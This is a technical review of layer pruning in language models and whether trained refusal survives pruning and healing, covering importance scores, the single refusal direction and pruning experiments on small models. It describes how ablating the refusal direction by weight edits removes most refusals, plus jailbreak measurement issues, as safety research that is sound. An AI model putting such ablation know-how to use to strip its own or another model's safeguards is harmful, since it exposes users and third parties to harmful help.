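# Refusal Data in Layer-Importance Scores, and the Recovery of Safety Behaviour after Layer Pruning

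## Layer removal, healing and trained refusal

Depth pruning makes a large language model smaller by deleting whole layers after training. These models are transformers, which are stacks of layers of identical form. Some models with about one billion parameters have 16 layers, and one with 70 billion has 80. Practitioners remove the layers that a score rates as least important, sometimes two of them and sometimes half the stack, and then train the model briefly to repair the damage, a step they call healing. Researchers designed the scores and the repairs to preserve general ability, meaning how well the model predicts text and answers questions. Most chat models have also been trained to decline requests for help with harmful acts, but the usual procedure does not check whether they still do so after pruning and healing.

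### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector passes up through the stack, and each layer adds something to it. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on each position separately. If $x_l$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $l$, and $f_l$ is everything that the layer computes from it, then

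$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l).$$

After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, unroll the equation for a model of $L$ layers into a sum, in which the final vector is the embedded input plus one contribution from each layer:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} f_l(x_l).$$

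We can delete a layer because each layer adds its output to its input. Two vectors can only be added if they have the same length, so every layer takes in and gives out vectors of one fixed size. If we remove layer $l$ and pass $x_l$ directly to layer $l+1$, the model still runs without resizing any matrices.

The pruned model may not run well, because deleting layer $l$ removes the term $f_l(x_l)$ from the sum and also gives layer $l+1$ an input it did not receive in training. This changes that layer's output, and so the inputs of all the layers above it. Gromov and colleagues reason that the mismatch stays small where $x_{l+1}$ is already close to $x_l$, and that deleting an early layer should hurt more than deleting a late one, because the error passes through more of the network. Both expectations shaped how people now choose which layers to delete.

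### From calibration data to evaluation

Pruning starts with choosing calibration data, the text used to compute the importance score. A small amount is enough, and *Shortened LLaMA* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses ten samples from BookCorpus, a collection of books. Gromov and colleagues allow either neutral pretraining text or examples of the task the pruned model is meant for.

The next step is to score the layers. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced block influence, which compares a layer's input with its output. Gromov and colleagues measure an angle across a run of consecutive layers. Kim and colleagues leave out each layer in turn and record the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) on the calibration text. They also tried two other scores, one based on the size of the weights and one on gradients. Both rated the early layers as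 unimportant, although removing them wrecked the model, so Kim and colleagues used a rule of thumb that exempted the first four layers and the last two.

Deleting layers is simple. All layers have the same number of parameters, so the target size determines how many to remove. For example, cutting LLaMA-7B from 32 layers to 21 leaves 4.5 billion of its 6.7 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked layers in a single step because recomputing the scores after each deletion took much longer and mattered less than the retraining that followed.

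Healing varies far more between studies. Gromov and colleagues used 164 or 328 million tokens of C4, a large scrape of web text. They trained only small matrices (low-rank adapters, or LoRA) added to a model held at 4-bit precision, so that each experiment fitted on one graphics card. Kim and colleagues compared LoRA on 50,000 instruction-and-answer examples with continued pretraining, which updates every weight on a large general corpus. Continued pretraining did much better after heavy cuts. With 60% of the parameters of the chat model Vicuna-7B removed, average accuracy on seven commonsense tests was 40.1% after LoRA and 55.0% after continued pretraining, against 65.9% for the unpruned model. Another option is distillation, which trains the pruned model to match the unpruned model's outputs or internal states.

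Evaluation is the last step, and its results depend on the test. Gromov and colleagues removed around half of the layers of Llama-2 models before accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell abruptly to chance. But any amount of pruning reduced performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

### Why people delete layers

Deleting a layer removes its parameters and its share of both the computation per token and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) adds a practical advantage, that the pruned model needs no special kernels (the low-level routines that run on a graphics processor) because it is an ordinary transformer with fewer layers.

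Removing whole layers makes a model generate text faster, which narrowing the layers does not always do. When a model answers one user at a time, the processor spends most of its time fetching weights from memory rather than doing arithmetic. Kim and colleagues timed LLaMA-7B generating 128 tokens and found that removing 35% of its parameters as whole layers cut the time from 2.4 seconds to 1.6. Three methods that removed the same share by narrowing the layers took between 2.9 and 3.2 seconds, longer than the unpruned model, partly because the new matrix sizes suited the hardware badly. Pruning can also make a model small enough to run on a given device. Vicuna-13B did not fit on a 24-gigabyte consumer card until 21% of its parameters were removed.

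Much of the evidence on refusal comes from methods related to depth pruning. Width pruning keeps every layer but makes it narrower, for instance by removing attention heads. Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero without changing the size of the matrices. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it at lower precision, and Men and colleagues point out that it can be freely combined with layer removal.

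### How a chat model learns to refuse

Pretraining alone does not produce refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two pretrained models and their chat versions on 330 harmful instructions. A GPT-4 judge rated 68.6% of the pretrained Llama-2-7B's responses as harmful, compared with 0% for its chat version. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%.

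Developers close that gap in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations, including some in which a harmful request is politely refused. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train a reward model, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons directly, making the better response more probable relative to the worse one.

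*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for a family of fully open models, gives the share of safety data in one training recipe. Its Instruct models went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Safety datasets supplied 110,295 of the 2,152,112 fine-tuning prompts (about 5%) and 26,671 of the 259,922 DPO prompts (about 10%). These counts overstate the material on harmful requests, since one of the three safety datasets, CoCoNot, also covers questions that a model should decline because they are incomplete or beyond its capabilities. The reinforcement learning stage used general chat, mathematics and code. The 7-billion-parameter model's safety score was 89.5 after fine-tuning, 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 after reinforcement learning, so whatever safety behaviour the score measures was already present after fine-tuning.

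Refusal training therefore comes late, and it takes up a small part of a stage that is itself short compared with pretraining. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the broader claim that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly selects a format for using it. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of post-training. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to define the hypothesis precisely by measuring the shortest program that brings a given model to a given score. They found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the result applies to refusal only by analogy.

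Qi and colleagues have more direct evidence. Their chat models differed from the pretrained ones mainly in the first few tokens of a response. When they forced the pretrained Llama-2-7B to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. The pretrained model could evidently already continue a refusal but lacked the tendency to start one. Refusal is therefore a small change in output, but this result doesn't show which layers produce it. Pruning would affect a change spread across all the layers quite differently from one that depends on three or four.

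### The refusal direction

The main tool for locating refusal inside a model comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at each layer $l$ and at each token position $i$ in the short stretch of template text that follows the user's request. Averaging over each set gives two mean vectors, $\mu_i^{(l)}$ for the harmful prompts and $\nu_i^{(l)}$ for the harmless ones, and the candidate direction is the difference in means:

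$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}.$$

Each combination of layer and position yields one candidate. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on another 32 prompts of each kind while disturbing other behaviour least. This candidate is $r$, and $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one.

Two interventions then test whether the direction does anything. Ablation erases it, by subtracting from the residual stream its component along $\hat r$, at all layers and all token positions:

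$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} x.$$

If the model needs the direction to refuse, it should now comply with harmful requests. Addition does the reverse, replacing $x$ with $x' = x + r$ only at the layer $r$ came from. If the direction is enough to cause refusal, the model should refuse harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues found both effects in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Under addition, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) repeated both tests, as checks of necessity and sufficiency, on models compressed by weight pruning and quantization.

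Ablation can also be made permanent by editing the weights so that no part of the network writes along $\hat r$. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, this edit raised Qwen 7B's attack success rate, the share of requests it failed to refuse, from 7.0% to 79.2%. After the same edit, Llama-2 7B's rate was only 22.6% with its default system prompt, but 79.9% without it. Arditi and colleagues report that the edit had little effect on other capabilities, as measured by benchmarks.

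Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for eleven sets of prompts, from hate speech to requests with missing information, and found them clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts. Erasing the safety direction did not remove all refusals of the other kinds. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two further findings, that several directions can each control refusal and that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. The difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts may therefore mix harmfulness with refusal. The single direction is still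 useful as a working definition, provided that the two interventions confirm it in the model being studied.

### Two questions about pruning

The sum over layers shows how pruning could damage refusal unnoticed. A layer's contribution along the refusal direction is $\hat r^{\top} f_l(x_l)$. A layer may change the residual stream very little overall, and so rank among the first to be pruned, even though much of that change lies along $\hat r$. It may also make this contribution only on harmful prompts, in which case calibration on books or web text would not reveal it. This possibility follows from the definitions, but only experiments can show how often it occurs.

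Two questions are therefore whether importance scores should be calculated partly from refusal and harmfulness data, and whether fine-tuning or distillation after pruning restores refusal or only ability.

Dhoka and colleagues, who do test refusal, observe that most work on depth pruning reports perplexity or multiple-choice accuracy. Neither measure tests refusal. Perplexity on general text measures how well a model predicts ordinary prose, in which refusals of harmful requests rarely appear. A common way of scoring multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities of the answer letters, so the model never writes a response in which it could decline. The format interferes with refusal even when the questions are hazardous, as the title of *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) indicates.

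## How block influence and angular distance rank layers

Block influence and angular distance both measure the angle between the residual stream vector that enters a layer and the one that leaves it. Neither needs labels or gradients, and one forward pass over ordinary text is enough to score every layer. They differ in which token positions they use and in whether the deleted layers must be adjacent.

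### Block influence

Men and colleagues define the block influence of layer $l$ as

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{x_{l,t}\cdot x_{l+1,t}}{\lVert x_{l,t}\rVert\,\lVert x_{l+1,t}\rVert}\right],$$

where $x_{l,t}$ is the residual stream at token position $t$ as it enters layer $l$, and the average runs over every token of every calibration text. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between input and output. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a layer that leaves the direction of the stream alone scores 0.

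To score the layers, Men and colleagues run unlabelled text from PG19, a collection of books, through the model and record the stream before and after each layer. They compute each layer's score once, then delete layers, starting with the lowest-scoring, until the model reaches its target size.

The deleted layers were contiguous in all four models in the main experiments, although the rule does not require this. Counting from 0, the rule removed layers 21 to 29 of the 32 in Llama-2-7B and layers 26 to 35 of the 40 in Llama-2-13B. The cuts in two Baichuan2 models (a bilingual Chinese family) were almost the same. The rule therefore removes late layers but keeps the last few. Removing the very last layer raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Most of that increase comes from the layer's MLP, since removing only its attention raised perplexity to 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest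 that the final MLP works as part of the step that turns the vector into token probabilities.

The capability results made the method popular. Without any retraining, Llama-2-7B kept 86.3% of its average score over 13 benchmarks after losing nine layers, and Llama-2-13B kept 91.6% after losing ten. Two methods that narrow Llama-2-7B's layers instead of removing them kept 72.8% and 68.7% at a similar size. Llama-2-13B's MMLU score fell from 55.0 to 54.7 in the paper's results table, but the introduction gives the pruned model's score as 52.2.

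Pruning harmed text generation more than these averages show. On XSum, which asks for a one-sentence summary of an article, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 19.40 to 0.67 and Baichuan2-7B's from 20.82 to 0.04, while the two 13-billion-parameter models kept 75% and 61% of their scores. Men and colleagues guess that errors accumulate as a model generates text and that they harm larger models less. They also cut nine layers from a quantized copy of Llama-2-7B, and its perplexity rose from 8.03 to 40.78 while its MMLU score stayed at 43. Refusals are also generated text, so a steady MMLU score is weak evidence that a pruned model can still produce them.

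### Angular distance

Gromov and colleagues fix the number of layers to remove, $n$, before they score anything. For each possible starting layer $l$, they compare the stream entering layer $l$ with the stream entering layer $l+n$:

$$d(x_l, x_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_{l,T}\cdot x_{l+n,T}}{\lVert x_{l,T}\rVert\,\lVert x_{l+n,T}\rVert}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the last token of the text. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the last position is the only one whose vector depends on the whole text. Dividing by $\pi$ gives a scale on which 0 means the same direction, 0.5 a right angle and 1 the opposite direction. Gromov and colleagues averaged the distance over 10,000 samples from the validation part of C4. They then picked the starting layer with the smallest average,

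$$l^*(n) = \arg\min_l\, d(x_l, x_{l+n}),$$

and deleted layers $l^*$ to $l^*+n-1$. The cut is always one contiguous block.

For a single layer and a single token, either score can be calculated from the other, because $d = \arccos(1-\mathrm{BI})/\pi$. For longer blocks, they can disagree. Two neighbouring layers might each rotate the residual stream by a large angle, with the second largely reversing the first. Both layers then have high block influence, but the pair has a small angular distance.

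The choice of token could also matter for refusal. In a chat prompt, the last token belongs to the template text after the user's request. Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal directions in this template text. Angular distance would use only that last position, while block influence would average it with all the tokens of the request. In a C4 document, the last token is wherever the text ends.

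In most of the seven models that Gromov and colleagues tested, deep blocks had the smallest angular distances, but blocks containing the final layer had nearly the largest. The researchers therefore also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last, without measuring distances. Models pruned this way performed badly before healing, but afterwards they almost matched those pruned by angular distance.

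The share of layers a model could lose before its MMLU accuracy fell to chance depended on its family. It was about half in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Qwen was also the exception in the distance measurements, with patches of high similarity among its early layers. Gromov and colleagues think this explains why its accuracy collapsed after fewer layers were removed.

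They used Llama-2-70B to investigate what the deleted layers had been doing. Any amount of pruning lowered performance on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. MMLU scores stayed flat at first as layers were removed, even when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering. They took these results as initial evidence that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for knowledge, and that small errors do not build up over a long answer. The collapse on XSum seems to conflict with the last point, although it happened in models a tenth of the size.

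### Why late layers look removable

Part of the preference for late layers comes from how current models handle the size of the stream. In the common pre-norm design, each layer rescales its input to a standard size before applying attention and the MLP, so its update is roughly the same size however large the stream has become. The layer then adds this update to the unscaled stream, which grows as updates accumulate.

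Men and colleagues show that, in a model with random weights, the cosine between a layer's input and output approaches 1 with depth. They start from an earlier result that the expected squared norm of the residual stream after $L$ layers lies between $(1+L/2)d$ and $(1+3L/2)d$, where $d$ is now the dimension of the vector. The norm therefore grows like $\sqrt{L}$, while the updates that layers add to the stream do not.

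As a simplified example, suppose the embedded input is negligible and every layer adds an update of the same norm, at right angles to all earlier updates. After $l$ updates, the hidden state's norm is $\sqrt{l}$ times that of one update, so the cosine between the next layer's input and output is $\sqrt{l/(l+1)}$. That layer's block influence is 0.106 when $l=4$ and 0.016 when $l=30$, less than a sixth as much for an update of the same size.

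The two updates count equally in the final sum, though. Block influence compares an update with the stream when the layer adds it, but the model's prediction depends on the stream at the end. A late layer's low score therefore partly reflects what earlier layers added to the stream. Cutting late layers still has the advantage that fewer layers remain above the cut.

The derivation covers only untrained models, as Men and colleagues acknowledge, but they report the same high similarity between the inputs and outputs of deep layers in released models and in one they trained themselves. The derivation also implies that the final layer should be the most removable, but that layer is important.

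### Scores based on the model's output

Another way to rank layers is to remove one and measure how the predictions change. Song, Oh and colleagues (2024) tried this in *SLEB* after a similarity score worked poorly. That score, like block influence, was one minus the cosine between a layer's input and output. Deleting the lowest-scoring layers from OPT-6.7B and OPT-13B, two older open models, raised perplexity sharply. Their explanation is that later layers can amplify a small change, especially one made early in the network.

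Their second score runs the model $M$ with layer $j$ missing, written $M_j$, and measures its average loss on a calibration text of $K$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_K$:

$$S_j = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_{M_j}(w_k \mid w_{<k}).$$

Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so ranking by either gives the same order. Kim and colleagues used perplexity in *Shortened LLaMA*. The lowest-scoring layer is the one whose removal least worsens the model's predictions of that text.

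This worked better, but for OPT-6.7B it picked layers 3 to 8 and layer 10. Removing so many neighbouring layers together did harm, even though each was harmless to remove alone. Song and colleagues therefore delete one layer, recompute every score on the shortened model, and repeat. The recomputed scores selected layers 6, 7, 3, 24, 18, 30 and 11, in that order, and perplexity rose much less. They calibrated on 128 samples from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The removed layers need not be contiguous and are not always late in the model. The method removed mostly early layers from OPT-13B and mostly middle and late ones from Llama-2-13B. Removing 20% of layers lowered average accuracy on five tests from 69.0% to 56.8% for Llama-2-7B and from 76.6% to 70.8% for Llama-2-70B.

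Taylor scores estimate the same kind of damage without deleting anything. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the calibration text, setting a weight $w$ to zero changes it by about $-w\,\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial w$, the first term of a Taylor expansion. Adding up the absolute values over a layer's weights gives

$$I_l = \sum_{w \in \text{layer } l} \left| w\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} \right|,$$

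and the layers with the lowest totals go first. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and deleting an entire layer is not a small change. This may be part of why Kim and colleagues had to protect the early layers by hand when they used it.

Output scores take far longer to compute than cosine scores. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) timed the removal of 25% of LLaMA-3-8B on one graphics card, recomputing the scores after each deletion. The cosine score took 9 minutes on average, the perplexity score 4.6 hours and the Taylor score 10.4 hours.

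The extra time does not reliably produce a better model. Hinostroza and colleagues pruned LLaMA-3-8B using calibration text drawn from eight benchmarks. The pruned model averaged 60.1% on those benchmarks when they chose layers by cosine, 56.1% by Taylor score and 47.1% by perplexity, compared with 70.0% for the unpruned model. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) re-ran the older methods on newer models without healing. Each cell below gives average perplexity on three text collections, then average accuracy on nine commonsense tests. The unpruned Llama-3.1-8B scores 8.5 and 67.8%, and the unpruned Qwen3-8B 13.7 and 68.1%.

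| Model and cut | Block influence | SLEB | Shortened LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 7 of 32 layers | 67.2 / 57.1% | 679.2 / 44.9% | 18.6 / 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 9 of 32 layers | at least 2,000 / 41.3% | 769.3 / 38.5% | 34.4 / 46.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, 7 of 36 layers | 262.7 / 51.5% | 79.0 / 48.5% | 21.1 / 54.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, 9 of 36 layers | 1,054.8 / 48.5% | 330.6 / 42.5% | 26.5 / 51.7% |

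Yun and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so their baselines deserve some caution. The SLEB figures in particular are much worse than those Song and colleagues reported for Llama-2. Still, the first row shows that even two measures of general ability can favour different choices of which layers to remove. Pruning by block influence gave a perplexity more than three times that of Shortened LLaMA, but accuracy almost eight points higher.

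The methods also remove different layers. Shortened LLaMA removed layers 8 to 12, 25 and 26 from Llama-3.1-8B, and layers 2, 15 to 18, 20 and 21 from Qwen3-8B. Most of these are well before the run of late layers that pruning by block influence removed from the Llama-2 models. The choice of score can therefore determine whether middle layers are kept, even when refusal is not considered.

Hinostroza and colleagues propose using the quantity of interest itself. If $a$ is the full model's accuracy on a task, $a_{-l}$ its accuracy without layer $l$, and $r$ the accuracy of random guessing, their score is

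$$R_l = 1 - \frac{\max(a_{-l}-r,\,0)}{a-r},$$

provided that the full model does better than chance. A score of 1 means that losing the layer wipes out everything above guessing, and a negative score means that the model improves without it. Deleting layers by this score left LLaMA-3-8B with an average of 65.0% in the comparison above, five points more than cosine. On HellaSwag the model kept over 75% accuracy with 22% of its layers gone. At least some of the immediate loss that Gromov and colleagues saw on reasoning tests may therefore come from how they chose the layers, although the models differ and so does the procedure, which here removes layers one at a time.

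### What a similarity score leaves out

A similarity score measures how much a layer changes the stream, relative to the stream, but not how later layers use that change. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a layer can have an arbitrarily low score and still be essential. For any small number $\epsilon$ and any set of distinct labelled texts, they construct a transformer that classifies every text correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has a cosine score of exactly $\epsilon$. Removing that layer makes every answer wrong. The construction requires later layers to amplify the small change, and other layers to make large changes in parts of the vector that do not affect the answer, which raises their scores without making them more important.

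Layer 16 of OLMo, an open model with 32 layers, comes close to the case in the existence proof, which does not itself show that trained models behave this way. The layer has a low cosine score, yet removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets and reduced one science test to chance. A perfect score would have a strongly negative correlation with the change in accuracy on removal. Across the 28 middle layers and ten datasets, the cosine score's correlation was moderate in Pythia ($-0.46$), weak in Mistral ($-0.23$) and very weak in OLMo ($-0.15$).

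Hinostroza and colleagues also report that cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Exact rank is a strict test, since a random ordering of 28 layers would miss it 96.4% of the time, and near misses do little harm. Their rate of substantial errors, 53.6%, is more useful. Men and colleagues found that block influence is higher for layers whose removal raises perplexity more, but they included the first and last layers, which are obviously important and easy to rank. Hinostroza and colleagues left out two layers at each end for that reason.

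*Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) favours cosine similarity because it does not depend on the vectors' lengths and picks the same layers on different pretraining texts. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) argues that alignment between two vectors need not reflect how much information a layer contributes, and ranks layers by the entropy of their outputs instead.

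A simple example with invented numbers shows the problem for refusal. Suppose the residual stream has norm 100 at the last token of a harmful prompt and has no component yet along the refusal direction $\hat r$. Layer A adds an update of norm 10 that lies entirely along $\hat r$, and so at right angles to the stream. Layer B, also acting on a stream of norm 100, adds an update of norm 30 at right angles to both the stream and $\hat r$. No other layer writes along $\hat r$.

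When an update of norm $u$ is at right angles to a stream of norm $s$, the cosine between input and output is $s/\sqrt{s^2+u^2}$. This is $100/\sqrt{10{,}100} \approx 0.995$ for layer A and $100/\sqrt{10{,}900} \approx 0.958$ for layer B.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the update | 10 | 30 |
| Part of the update along $\hat r$ | 10 | 0 |
| Cosine of input and output | 0.995 | 0.958 |
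| Block influence | 0.005 | 0.042 |
| Angular distance | 0.032 | 0.093 |

Both scores rank A as less important than B. B's block influence is more than eight times A's, because for small updates block influence grows with the square of $u/s$. Anyone using either score to choose which of the two layers to remove would delete A and lose the whole refusal signal, whereas deleting B would have left that signal intact.

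Layers in a real model are unlikely to have such separate roles. If several layers write along $\hat r$, removing one may only weaken the signal, and the model might still refuse. How concentrated the signal is has to be measured.

Computing block influence on harmful prompts would still give layer A a low rank, because the figures in the table already describe a harmful prompt. With an output score such as perplexity, the choice of calibration text can change A's rank. Removing A would hardly change the loss on Wikipedia articles, so a perplexity score computed on them would also rank A among the layers to remove. But if the calibration text consisted of harmful requests followed by refusals, removing A would sharply raise the loss at the first words of the reply, and A would rank among the layers to keep.

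## What layer removal does to refusal

A pruned model may refuse fewer harmful requests because it now helps with them, or because it can no longer write a coherent reply. The first is a safety problem and the second mostly isn't, but several common safety scores do not distinguish between the two.

### Measuring refusal in a damaged model

Any test of refusal needs two rates. The refusal rate $H$ is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines, and over-refusal $O$ is the share of harmless prompts that it declines. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, subtract one from the other to get the refusal gap:

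$$G = H - O.$$

The gap measures how well refusals track harmfulness, regardless of how often the model refuses overall. It is zero for a model that refuses every prompt ($H = O = 1$), for one that refuses none ($H = O = 0$), and for one that refuses 40% of prompts at random.

Harmful compliance is the share of harmful prompts that receive real, on-topic help. It is usually smaller than $1-H$, because a reply can also be garbled or off-topic. Compliance therefore may not rise by as much as the refusal rate falls. Attack success rates that count every reply without a refusal also include the garbled and off-topic ones.

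Dhoka and colleagues score safety with the average of two success rates, refusing unsafe prompts and answering benign ones:

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H + (1 - O)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + G).$$

A model that ignores what the prompt asks scores 0.5, and this makes ordinary retention (the score after pruning divided by the score before) misleading. If a model starts at 0.83 and loses all ability to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, its retention is still 0.60. Dhoka and colleagues therefore also report chance-corrected retention, which subtracts the chance score $\kappa$ from both numbers:

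$$\frac{B_{\text{pruned}} - \kappa}{B_{\text{full}} - \kappa} = \frac{G_{\text{pruned}}}{G_{\text{full}}} \quad \text{when } \kappa = 0.5.$$

For refusal, the corrected figure is simply the share of the refusal gap that survives.

None of these formulas helps if the classifier mislabels the replies. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found a clear case in weight pruning, which they report in *Beyond Perplexity*. They pruned Llama-2 models by several methods, gave them prompts designed to provoke toxic text, and scored the continuations with automatic classifiers. At high rates of magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, Llama-2-13B's measured toxicity fell almost to zero, as did its rate of negative remarks about social groups. Xu and colleagues write that its output was "not even language", but the classifiers labelled it harmless. On multiple-choice tests of stereotyping,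 where the model picks an answer instead of writing one, bias stayed level or rose under the other pruning methods.

Intact models show a milder version of the same problem. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models and found that smaller models could have lower attack success rates than larger ones, because they often failed to follow complicated jailbreak prompts and produced irrelevant output.

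Azizi and colleagues discard broken text before they score safety. Their filter measures the fraction of three-word sequences that have already appeared in the same answer and the fraction of neighbouring word pairs in which a word repeats itself. An answer counts as coherent if the first is at most 0.25 and the second at most 0.02. They set these thresholds on the output of unmodified models, where the filter kept between 92% and 100% of answers. They then use a safety model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, to judge whether each remaining answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal, and they also check for common refusal openings.

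Filtering out broken answers raised the harmful compliance of one damaged model in the study from 0.381 to 0.905, because most of its answers were broken and had counted as non-compliant. But only 42 of 260 answers passed the filter, so the higher figure comes from a small and perhaps unrepresentative sample. The filter also cannot detect nonsense that doesn't repeat.

Dhoka and colleagues used a simpler method. They counted a reply as a refusal if any of 27 phrases appeared in its first 300 characters. One of them labelled 240 replies by hand, without seeing which model had written them, and agreed with the phrase matcher on 92%. The matcher found 88% of the hand-labelled refusals, and 94% of the replies it flagged were refusals. Small differences in text can cause this method to fail. An early version missed every refusal written with a curly apostrophe, which Llama-3.2 uses, so they had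 to rescore the safety results.

Phrase matching can fail much more badly on unusual text. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in low-resource languages, which have little training text. The attacks' mean success rate was 96.0% by phrase matching, but 2.7% when a language model judged the content. Phrase matching counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless.

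A toxicity or harm classifier may label a broken model's output safe, while a phrase matcher records that the model has stopped refusing, so the two kinds of classifier err in opposite directions.

### Pruning four small models

Dhoka and colleagues ran the most direct test of refusal after depth pruning. They pruned four instruction-tuned models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters and tested six abilities before and after: function calling, school mathematics, structured output, knowledge, refusal and instruction following. For refusal, they used 100 unsafe and 100 benign prompts from XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution whose benign prompts superficially resemble unsafe ones.

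They ranked the layers by block influence, computed on their own healing data, and never removed the first layer. They excluded the first token from the average because it acts as an attention sink, a position that attracts a large share of attention regardless of its content. Counting from 0, they removed layers 12 and 13 from Llama-3.2-1B, 8 and 13 from OLMo-2-1B, 6 and 20 to 22 from SmolLM2-1.7B, and 13 to 16 and 24 to 26 from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Three of these four cuts are not contiguous, and they remove middle layers as well as late ones, unlike the cuts the same score produced in Llama-2.

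The researchers chose how many layers to remove from each model so that the damage would be measurable without destroying every ability. Removing four of the 16 layers in Llama-3.2-1B had left five of the six abilities at chance level, so they removed two. Because the number was chosen separately for each model, the results can show which abilities fail first within a model, but not which model is most robust.

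All four models refused fewer unsafe prompts after layer removal. Their refusal rates ranged from 66% to 97% before removal and from 29% to 51% after. The table gives the chance-corrected retention of each ability, where 1 means no damage and 0 means performance at chance level.

| Model | Layers removed | Function calling | Maths | Structured output | Knowledge | Refusal | Instruction following |
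|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Three of the models lost more than 60% of their refusal gap. Without the correction, their safety retention would be 0.75 to 0.80, which could make them look mostly intact. Still, in the average ranking across models, refusal held up better than every other ability except instruction following. Function calling and mathematics kept at most 0.07 of their score in every model.

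Part of that ordering probably comes from the tests. To solve a mathematics problem, a model must make several correct steps in a row and end with the exact number, while a refusal needs one phrase near the start of the reply. The same damage to the network could easily spoil the mathematics and spare the refusal. The sample is also small, and Dhoka and colleagues put the confidence interval at about ±0.1 for each ability. The difference between 0.37 and 0.39 is therefore not meaningful, but the gap from mathematics is clear in all four models.

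Pruning made Qwen2.5-1.5B refuse fewer benign prompts as well as fewer unsafe ones, and made it worse at telling the two apart. The unpruned model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of benign ones, a gap of 0.46. The pruned model kept 37% of that gap, or about 0.17. Since it refused 29% to 51% of unsafe prompts, it must have refused roughly 12% to 34% of benign ones.

### Lost refusals or broken text

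Dhoka and colleagues did not judge whether the unrefused replies to unsafe prompts were harmful, and they describe no filter for incoherent text. Some of the pruned models clearly had trouble writing. Llama-3.2-1B produced parseable JSON (a standard data format) for 10% of the structured-output prompts, and Qwen2.5-1.5B for 16%. The replies these two models gave instead of refusals could be harmful or incoherent.

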